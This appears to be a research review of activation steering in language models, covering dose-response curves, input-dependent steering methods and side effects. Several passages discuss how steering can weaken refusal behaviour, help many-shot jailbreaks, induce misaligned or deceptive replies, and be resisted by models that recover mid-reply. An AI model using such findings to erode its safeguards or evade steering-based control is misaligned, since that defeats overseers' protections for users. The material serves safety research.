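The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using yes-or-no questions about whether it would make a given statement. The questions covered five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, and the prompts contained up to 128 examples. Predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fitting, and predicted and measured transition points had a correlation of 0.97.

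These transitions matter for safety because some attacks fill a long prompt with examples of harmful answers. A steering vector that seems to have almost no effect on short prompts could let such an attack succeed with far fewer examples, and a vector that steers against harmful answers could raise the number required.

The formula treats steering as a bias because it has no term that multiplies m by N. Steering moves the curve of probability against examples to the left or right, whereas a change in gain would alter γ and make the curve steeper or flatter. The good fit supports a bias, but a correlation of 0.98 could still be consistent with a small change in gain. A sharper test would add a term in mN^(1−ρ) and check whether predictions improve.

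The formula also describes averages over many prompts, not individual inputs. The average of many different curves can look like a single sigmoid, so the fit doesn't show that steering affects each input equally. Braun and colleagues used questions from the same collection and also found mostly positive average shifts, even though a third of inputs shifted in the opposite direction. The fit holds only over a limited range of strengths, up to 3 in either direction for three of the personas and 1.5 for the other two. In at least one other model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

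### Where dose curves turn over

Inputs can differ in how much steering they need, even if steering changes every logit at a constant rate. In the idealised model of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, steering with strength α adds αM to a token's logit, where M depends on how strongly the token is associated with the target concept. As α increases, most tokens become more likely and then less likely. A token's probability peaks when its M equals the average M of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at that α.

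The dose at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt. Suppose three tokens have M values of 0, 1 and 2. If their initial probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, the middle token peaks at α = 2.25. If they are 50%, 30% and 20%, it peaks at α = 0.46. A dose of 1 is therefore below the peak on the first prompt and above it on the second. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than those within it, which leaves a range of doses where the concept is likely but the output has not yet narrowed to a few words.

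Bas and Novak measured how steering strength affected 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples, added it at one layer with coefficients from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. For most behaviours, the trait score rose to a peak at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient increased. A minority of traits, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering.

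The simpler explanation for the fall in the trait curve at high strengths is that too much steering makes the text incoherent, and a judge can hardly find a trait in incoherent text. The curve does resemble the inverted U for noradrenaline. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same pattern for misaligned replies, which became more common at low strengths and less common at high strengths, where the output was degenerating.

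Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling the same model to show each behaviour. The table gives average trait scores out of 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. This is plausible and fits the regulatory reading. A constant vector can favour one way of responding throughout a reply, but imitating Marie Curie requires different facts at different points. A prompt leaves her name in the context, where attention heads can use it to retrieve those facts.

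The ranking is less certain than the conclusion implies. In the dose experiment, persona archetypes and formatting had the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower and declined earlier. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both comparisons. Steering also produced hallucination scores more than 60 points higher than prompting did, but steered replies averaged only 44 out of 100 for relevance, and a judge may count irrelevant replies as hallucinations.

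The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict which behaviours would steer well (r = −0.045). This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' findings, because two groups can be far apart even when the individual differences between them point in many directions. More training data did help at high steering coefficients. For a vegan persona, vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose past the point where vectors from smaller datasets peaked.

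Comparing inputs at a single dose can be misleading because the ratio between their responses can change with the dose. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) borrows a method from pharmacology to compare steering in chat and in agent tasks. It fits a full dose curve for each setting, then compares the doses that produce half the full effect. Suppose these doses are 4 in chat and 6 in agent tasks, and the curves are otherwise identical sigmoids with a slope of 1. At a dose of 4, the response is 50% in chat and 12% in agent tasks, a ratio of about 4. At a dose of 8, the responses are 98% and 88%, a ratio of about 1.1.

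The same method could test the bias account on individual inputs. Under a pure bias, the curves for all inputs should have the same slope in log-odds, and inputs that start further from the behaviour should need larger doses. Curves with different slopes or opposite directions would rule out a pure bias.

### Do vectors track concepts or likely answers?

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for reversals, which is that a vector meant to represent correctness or safety may instead track how likely the model was to give each answer. An answer's "basin" is the set of all replies that lead to it, and the basin's mass is their total probability. If a model reaches the answer 12 by two routes with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the mass of 12 is 0.5.

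Models usually assign more probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, so a vector built from the contrast between them could reflect either correctness or probability. To separate the two, the researchers trained linear probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelling the more probable answer in each pair as the higher. On new science questions with four options, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer its highest score 78% of the time. Choosing the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token was right only 50% of the time. The probe could still succeed by finding probable answers if these were usually correct.

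In their steering experiment, Yu and colleagues averaged the difference between Gemma-3-4B's activations for correct and wrong answers, using questions where the correct answer was also the more likely one. They then added this vector on two groups of new questions about social bias and safety, one where the correct answer was already more likely and one where the wrong answer was. In both groups, the vector favoured the answer that was already more likely.

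Steering strengthened whichever preference the model already had, which looks more like an increase in gain than a constant push towards correct answers. A constant push would have helped in both groups. However, a simple change in gain also requires the changes to be proportional to the initial log-odds, and their direction alone can't show that. Plotting the changes against the initial log-odds would test it.

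It is unclear how a fixed vector could have this effect. Entropy neurons show that one signal can flatten all of a model's preferences, and a vector that opposed such a signal would sharpen them. The study did not look for this mechanism.

The claim in the paper's subtitle that researchers "are not probing or steering concepts" goes well beyond the evidence. The steering reversal comes from one model and two benchmarks. Correctness is also an unusual concept, because a model's probability for an answer is partly an estimate of whether that answer is correct. Refusal vectors and the wedding vector behave differently, since both produced responses that were not the most likely ones before steering.

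The possible explanations for the reversals that Braun and colleagues found make different predictions about which inputs should reverse.

| Explanation | Inputs that should move the wrong way |
|---|---|
| Constant bias | None |
| Bias weakened by normalisation | Those where the behaviour was already very likely |
| Higher gain | Those where the model leaned against the behaviour |
| Push towards one answer word | Those where the other word shows the behaviour |

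Sorting the reversed inputs by unsteered log-odds and by answer word would help distinguish these explanations. More than one could be correct, since the share of reversed inputs differs so much between behaviours.

### Recovery during steering

Steering can also fail because a model returns to its task partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards body positions while explaining how to calculate a probability, began with standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

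Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. The improvement rate was below 1% in the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. None of 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. Recovery was most common when the steering strength was slightly below the chosen level. Weaker steering than this left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive.

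The model doesn't need to detect the vector to restart its reply. When the unsteered model continued from the beginning of a steered reply, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Reading the irrelevant text is evidently enough to cause a restart, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

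Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues kept steering the model and compared its continuations from three starting points. Relevance scores averaged 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after relevant text from an unsteered reply, and 54.5 in the model's own text after a correction. They conclude that relevant context accounts for only about half of the recovery. However, they selected these episodes because the model had recovered, so selection may explain some of the remaining difference.

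McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with self-correction. Setting these to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8% of replies, while removing comparable random features did not. Instructing the model to stop and return to the subject if it went off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%. Both results show that experimenters can change how often the model recovers, but not that it has a dedicated system for monitoring its activations. They cite work by Jack Lindsey (2025), which found that models can sometimes detect a vector an experimenter has added.

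This recovery happens within a single reply, largely through the text the model has written, while the model's weights stay fixed. It is more like a person noticing an error and starting again, and has little in common with the way a body adapts to a drug. With repeated doses, receptors may become less sensitive, so that the same dose has a smaller effect and stopping the drug causes the opposite effect. McKenzie and colleagues compare the recovery to the brain's control of attention, but they call the parallel suggestive rather than tight.

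A closer parallel would be compensation inside the network. Earlier researchers found that when they removed one layer's output, later layers partly made up for the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. Later layers might similarly counteract an added steering vector. To test this, researchers could measure how much of the vector remains after each layer at several steering strengths, and do the same for a random vector of equal length as a comparison.

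Verbal recovery can't explain the reversals that Braun and colleagues found, because they measured the logits for a single answer token, before the model had written anything it could correct. Even in longer replies, recovery has a success rate of only 3.8%, so it accounts for few of the failures. It could still matter for safety, because recovery that protects a model from a malicious vector may also undo a vector that makes the model safer.

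*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that such resistance will grow with capability, until any steering strong enough to work also makes the model incoherent. In its Gemma tests, the range of usable strengths was narrower in larger models, but the bias account predicts the same result without any resistance. If a larger model gives the true answer a higher probability, the false answer starts at lower log-odds and needs a stronger push. A push of 5 raises the false answer's probability to 73% if its log-odds start at −4, but leaves it below 1% if they start at −10.

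## Side effects, and interventions that depend on the input

When a steering vector fails on some inputs, a user can increase its strength until it works on them, but this also steers all other inputs more strongly. The side effects have at least three causes. Normalisation rescales the sum of the vector and the original activation, so a long vector reduces the original activation's contribution. A constant vector also changes the activations on inputs that didn't need steering. The vector's direction may overlap with directions that control other behaviours.

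Two controls help to separate the causes: a random vector of the same length, and the same vector with its sign reversed.

| Cause of the side effect | Random vector of the same length | Same vector, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Content crowded out | Similar damage | Similar damage |
| Push where it isn't wanted | Little effect | Opposite error |
| Overlap with another behaviour | Little effect | Other behaviour moves the opposite way |

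### Behaviour against capability

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much ability models lose when steering works. The study used difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each vector and sign, Raj looked for the strength that changed behaviour most while keeping losses on three tests of knowledge and common sense within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Even the lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within the limit. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions.

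| Budget | Settings with a usable strength, out of 56 | Settings that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The average shift in behaviour was 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Most failures came from the capability tests. With a 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still shifted the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within it.

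The strictest budget may exaggerate the problem, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 8% of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy doesn't change, but the confidence interval for the change extends more than 1 point below zero, so the setting fails.

The budgets also protected only the abilities that Raj tested during selection. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K figure is rough because each setting was tested on 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear decline. The rise in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the vector's length relative to the residual stream. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but so would any disturbance that grows with steering strength.

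Raj's free-text results provide more evidence about the cause. A language model scored replies from 0 to 4 for each behaviour, with no indication of which replies came from a steered model. Half the difference between the scores under positive and negative steering is the part of the effect that reverses with the vector. The average of those two scores minus the unsteered score is the part that doesn't reverse.

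| Behaviour | Vector reversed | Unsteered | Vector added | Part that reverses | Part that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The sycophancy vector mostly had the effect its label describes. The hallucination vector made the models hallucinate more with either sign, which looks like general disturbance, since a disturbed model is likely to get more facts wrong. The split between the labelled effect and general disturbance is approximate because the two signs could have different strengths and there were only 24 prompts per behaviour. Raj also excluded 12 of 288 sets of replies because at least one reply in each set never ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and multiple-choice tests could not have revealed the problem.

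### What random vectors can rule out

Raj compared the steering vectors with three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with randomly swapped labels, and random vectors adjusted to disturb unrelated prompts equally. On average, none of the controls shifted the target behaviour much.

Random vectors push towards a behaviour about as often as against it, so their average effect would be near zero even if each one had a large effect. The fairer comparison is with the spread of their effects, which Raj could estimate only roughly from 20 vectors per setting.

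In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used 960 interventions on Qwen3-14B and found a different weakness in each common control. Random directions are nearly all perpendicular to the vector under test, so they provide little evidence about directions that resemble it. Vectors computed from shuffled labels often keep much of the original direction.

Simple arithmetic explains the second problem. In the sets that Braun and colleagues found easiest to steer, a typical training difference has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of about 1.7. Averaging N differences with random signs shrinks both parts by a factor of about √N, so their ratio stays the same. The shuffled vector therefore typically has a cosine of about 0.5 or −0.5 with the real one, however many examples there are, while a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 or −0.016. A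 shuffled vector may steer quite well for this reason, and its success wouldn't show that the real vector works by general disturbance.

The most useful control for side effects is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, tested on mathematics and perplexity as well as on the target behaviour. If the random vector does as much damage, the steering vector's direction isn't the cause.

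### Invented facts in summaries

The harm from misplaced steering is easiest to see when the input contains the right answer. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarised chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. The vectors controlled topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, and the researchers usually tested each setting on 250 texts.

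Strong steering damaged the summaries in two stages. In the first, the models invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that the source didn't mention. A constant push towards positive sentiment has this effect because it also acts on sentences where the source contains nothing positive. Sentiment vectors caused more invented facts than readability vectors, perhaps because simpler wording requires no new facts.

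At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector, as crowding out predicts, since stronger steering makes the output depend less on the prompt. Because the study had no random-vector control, we can't tell how much of the damage any vector of the same length would cause, regardless of its direction.

Prompting had a negligible effect on the quality of the summaries. In the smallest Llama model, prompting raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models the two methods were about equally effective.

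Combining prompting with steering gave the best compromise. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment as much as steering alone at about 1.5. At a third of the strength, a short vector should cause about a ninth of the loss from rescaling. The combination still damaged the text at high strengths, sometimes more than steering alone did.

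Braun and colleagues also tried a simple form of conditional steering in a smaller Gemma model. Before each token, they checked how far the activation lay along the line from the average negative example to the average positive one. If it had passed the positive average, they did not steer at that token. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control.

### Overlap with other behaviours

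Raj measured overlap by steering towards each behaviour and recording the effect on the other six. The vector's length was always 20% of the typical length of the residual stream. At that strength, rescaling removes only about 2% of the original content at the steered layer, so crowding out should matter little there.

The effects on other behaviours were mostly small, averaging 3.6 points at the most sensitive depth, about 40% of the way through the model, and 0.6 to 1.6 points elsewhere. The cosine between two vectors weakly predicted the direction in which the second behaviour would move (a rank correlation of 0.29) but barely predicted how far (0.04). A low cosine with a refusal vector therefore does not guarantee safety, as the compliant persona vector also showed.

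Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found that steering vectors made from harmless data weakened models' safety behaviour, both when the vectors were meant to make models more compliant and when they were meant to produce a set output format. The compliance result is unsurprising, since a constant push against refusing harmless requests also acts on harmful ones. The formatting result is more worrying because a developer would have little reason to expect it.

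### Leaving harmless inputs alone

If the problem is a push where it isn't wanted, the obvious remedy is to make the push disappear there. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, did this for refusal by computing the added vector from the activation itself:

h' = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ should map the activation of a harmful prompt to the refusal vector r, and that of a harmless prompt to zero. To get zero for harmless prompts, the researchers looked for directions in which harmless activations have almost no component, known as their null space, and applied Δ only to the part of the activation h that lies in those directions. They then fitted Δ to harmful prompts by least squares.

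Because the target for every harmful prompt is the same vector r, the solution simplifies to

h' = h + λ(w·h)r

where w is a learned direction that detects harmful prompts. Suppose harmless activations are (3, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful one is (4, 2). With w = (0, 0.5), the detector gives 0, 0 and 1, so only the harmful prompt receives the vector. An activation of (4, 1) would receive half of it.

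An intervention that depends on the input comes much closer to gain than a fixed vector can. In the refusal example, adding 3 to the log-odds of refusal for the harmful request alone widens the gap between it and the harmless one from 4 to 7, whereas a bias would leave the gap at 4. This selectivity also resembles that of the noradrenaline bursts in the monkeys' lever task, which followed targets but hardly ever distractors.

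The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven kinds of attack that disguise harmful requests. The utility score averages the share of safe questions answered on XSTest, the quality of general replies, and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. The threshold method, CAST, adds a refusal vector only when an activation is similar enough to the activations produced by known harmful prompts.

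| Model and measure | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Threshold | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, attacks blocked | 48% | 100% | 81% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, utility | 67 | 29 | 30 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attacks blocked | 21% | 100% | 67% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, utility | 78 | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| Gemma-2-9B, attacks blocked | 25% | 99% | 73% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B, utility | 64 | 2 | 25 | 62 |

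AlphaSteer kept most of the fixed vector's protection with almost none of its side effects. The threshold method, a conditional intervention, scored zero on both mathematics sets in all three models, apparently because it misclassified the problems as harmful prompts.

AlphaSteer protects harmless prompts only if they resemble those in its sample. A large sample usually uses every direction at least slightly, so the researchers had to treat the least-used directions as unused. The detector misses any evidence of harm in the other directions, which could let some disguised requests through. In Llama, the method blocked only 63% of one kind of attack. Sheng and colleagues also note that its effectiveness on larger models and reasoning models is unknown.

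### A different vector for each cluster

*AlphaSteer* varies the strength of one vector, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, vary the direction. Their method sorts the activations of each selected attention head into a few clusters, separately for examples with and without the behaviour. It pairs the clusters so that the vectors between them,

vᵢ = Cᵢ⁺ − Cᵢ⁻

point in directions as similar as possible. Here Cᵢ⁺ and Cᵢ⁻ are the centres of a pair. When the model runs, one version uses the vector belonging to the nearest cluster. The other uses the vector with the smallest part perpendicular to the current activation.

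The second rule limits how far steering turns the activation. If the activation is (4, 0) and the candidate vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 3), the rule picks (3, 1), because adding it turns the activation by 8 degrees, while adding (1, 3) would turn it by 31. The method should therefore displace less of the original content.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. Across six models, the perpendicular rule raised the score by an average of 34% compared with no steering. A fixed vector for each head raised it by 16%, and the best of the other methods by 17%.

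In Llama 2, the fixed vector lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.51, while the perpendicular rule raised it to 0.79. Wang and colleagues report that refusals fell from 37% of answers to 31% with the fixed vector, although they also say that it pushed the model into refusing. Uninformative answers rose from 37% to 45% with the same vector, so the increase must have come from answers that were not refusals. With the perpendicular rule, refusals fell to 8%.

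The effect of a neuromodulator also depends on local conditions, through the receptors on each cell. IDEEA chooses a vector by matching each head's activations to a cluster, but it adds that vector at the same strength for every input that uses it. It is best described as a set of biases with a rule for choosing between them. The number of clusters must also be tuned, and vectors added in early layers change the activations used to choose clusters for later heads.

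### Staying within the normal range

In-distribution steering, the method of Vogels and colleagues, keeps the direction fixed and sets the strength separately at each token and layer. It uses the largest α that satisfies

d(h + αs) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance from typical activations with the behaviour, and ε is a distance that 95% of those examples stay within. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the examples vary little. The researchers compute it after reducing the activations to a few main dimensions. If no α satisfies the condition, the method uses the one that brings the activation closest.

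Suppose typical activations have a mean of 5 along the vector and 0 perpendicular to it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, and ε is 2.

| Starting value along the vector | Starting value across it | Along the vector after adding 4 | After in-distribution steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The fixed vector moves the second activation far outside the normal range, while the adaptive method moves both ordinary activations to 7. The adaptive method regulates the model's state and, unlike activation capping, has an upper limit. But it erases the difference between the first two inputs, which makes the model less sensitive to whatever that difference meant, so it can't replace a method that raises gain.

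The researchers tested six models on free-text replies and measured the net share of unsuitable replies that steering corrected. The results for Gemma-2-2B show why it is useful to vary the steering strength. "Myopic reward" means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

| Method | Refusal | Myopic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength of 1 | 93% | 2% |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 69% | 22% |
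| In-distribution steering | 92% | 22% |

Neither fixed strength suited both behaviours, but the adaptive method roughly matched the better one for each behaviour. Averaged over three tasks, it corrected 43% to 64% of replies, depending on the model, compared with 26% to 41% for a fixed strength of 1. Its perplexity was 3% to 23% higher, depending on the model. The fixed strengths may also have been too weak for a fair comparison. In Gemma-2-2B, the average strength across layers and tokens was 0.08 for the fixed method and 0.12 to 0.33 for the adaptive one.

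An adaptive rule with a badly chosen target can be worse than a fixed vector. The study also tested MERA, which raises activations to a minimum value along the vector, much like capping. Vogels and colleagues calibrated that minimum on recognising spam text messages. On the refusal task, MERA raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity to 27.5, compared with 5.4 for in-distribution steering, and none of the replies that had been suitable before steering remained so.

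### Feedback between layers

Biological regulation often relies on feedback, in which the system measures an error and adjusts its response. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* borrows a standard engineering method, the PID controller, to compute the vector for each layer k:

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ_{j<k} r(j) + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The error r(k) is the average target activation minus the average activation of the examples to be changed. In the sequential version, the average for the examples to be changed already includes the effect of steering at earlier layers. The controller's first term depends on the current error, the second on the errors at earlier layers, and the third on how fast the error is changing. If the errors at three successive layers are 4, 2 and 1, and the constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the controller adds 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55 at the third layer. With only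 the first term, it would add 1.

The authors tested the method on toxic language, where it reduced toxicity further than an otherwise similar method with only the first term.

| Model and method | Toxic replies | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma2-2B, first term only | 0.68% | 14.92 | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-2B, PID | 0.51% | 15.22 | 51.3 |
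| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B, first term only | 1.21% | 9.83 | 64.2 |
| Llama3-8B, PID | 0.72% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Most of the reduction came from steering at all. The extra benefit is about the same size as the variation between runs, roughly 0.2 points in Gemma and 0.4 to 0.5 in Llama.

The biological comparison is also weaker than the name suggests. The errors are averages over training examples, so the feedback operates only while the researchers build the vectors. When a user sends a prompt, the model receives the same vectors whatever its state. In-distribution steering doesn't use a controller, but it responds more directly to the model's state because it measures each new activation.

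### Strengths learned from prompts

Prompts also change activations, but not equally at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same reply through Llama-3.2-3B with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. They found that the instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, and they saw similar patterns for other traits and models. A fixed vector applied at every token is therefore a poor imitation of a prompt.

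Their replacement learns the strength from the activation:

h' = h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·z

The vector z sets the direction, while w and b determine how much of it each token receives. If w·h + b is −1, 0.5 and 3 at three tokens, those tokens receive 0, 0.5 and 3 units of z. The researchers train z, w and b either to make the steered activations match those produced by a successful prompt, or to make the prompted reply more likely.

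This method is the closest of those here to phasic noradrenaline, which is released in bursts when something relevant happens. Above the threshold, it can also act as a gain, because the push grows with w·h. Whether it makes the model more sensitive to the right evidence depends on what w detects, and training the method to imitate a prompt doesn't ensure that w detects the right thing. If the prompt makes a model refuse everything, a method trained to imitate it would do the same.

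Heyman and Vandeputte report that their method outperforms constant steering across three benchmarks and compares well with prompting on two of them. The method requires training and a prompt that already works, and so far it replaces single instructions rather than full system prompts. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also makes the steering strength depend on the context, on the grounds that even a carefully tuned fixed coefficient may fail on new prompts.

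An independent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It evaluated 23 methods on two Gemma models, measuring how clearly replies expressed 500 concepts and the side effects on fluency, ability, safety and truthfulness. No activation steering method expressed the concepts better than prompting without causing more side effects overall. In the larger model, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers every layer raised expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures.

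The choice of concepts may favour prompting, because they came from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Many of these concern particular kinds of text, which a prompt can easily name. The comparison also didn't include AlphaSteer, IDEEA, in-distribution steering or PID steering. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the concept often still appeared, but the replies tended to become less fluent and less relevant, which could happen with any tuned vector.

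### Checks before relying on a vector

A useful first step is to express the dose as a fraction of the residual stream's length, which shows how much loss to expect from rescaling alone.

The next step is the gain test, which plots the log-odds under steering against the log-odds without it. If the log-odds come from sampled replies, the unsteered values should come from different samples from those used to choose the inputs, because noise can otherwise make the line look flatter than it is. Making the same plot for random vectors of equal length shows which changes are specific to the steering vector. With 20 random vectors, a vector with no specific effect would still produce a larger change than all of them about once in 21 attempts.

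| Result | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Line moves up but keeps its slope | Bias | Restrict the vector to inputs that need it |
| Line flattens, also with random vectors | Content crowded out | A shorter vector combined with a prompt |
| Line steepens, but not with random vectors | Higher gain | Test disguised inputs, where gain can amplify a mistake |
| Replies gain facts or topics absent from the prompt | Content | A prompt, or steering only where the topic belongs |

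Reversing the vector is another simple check. If adding and subtracting it both make the same behaviour worse, as with Raj's hallucination vector, reducing the steering strength is more likely to help than finding a better direction.

Users should also repeat their safety tests for every vector, even one that only changes formatting, and include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar. They should have at least one test of ability that they don't use to choose the strength. For a conditional method, the harmless examples should include unusual ones, such as mathematics problems and prompts in other languages, because these may trigger the detector by mistake. Someone also needs to read long replies to the end, because text can be incoherent even when multiple-choice scores are good.
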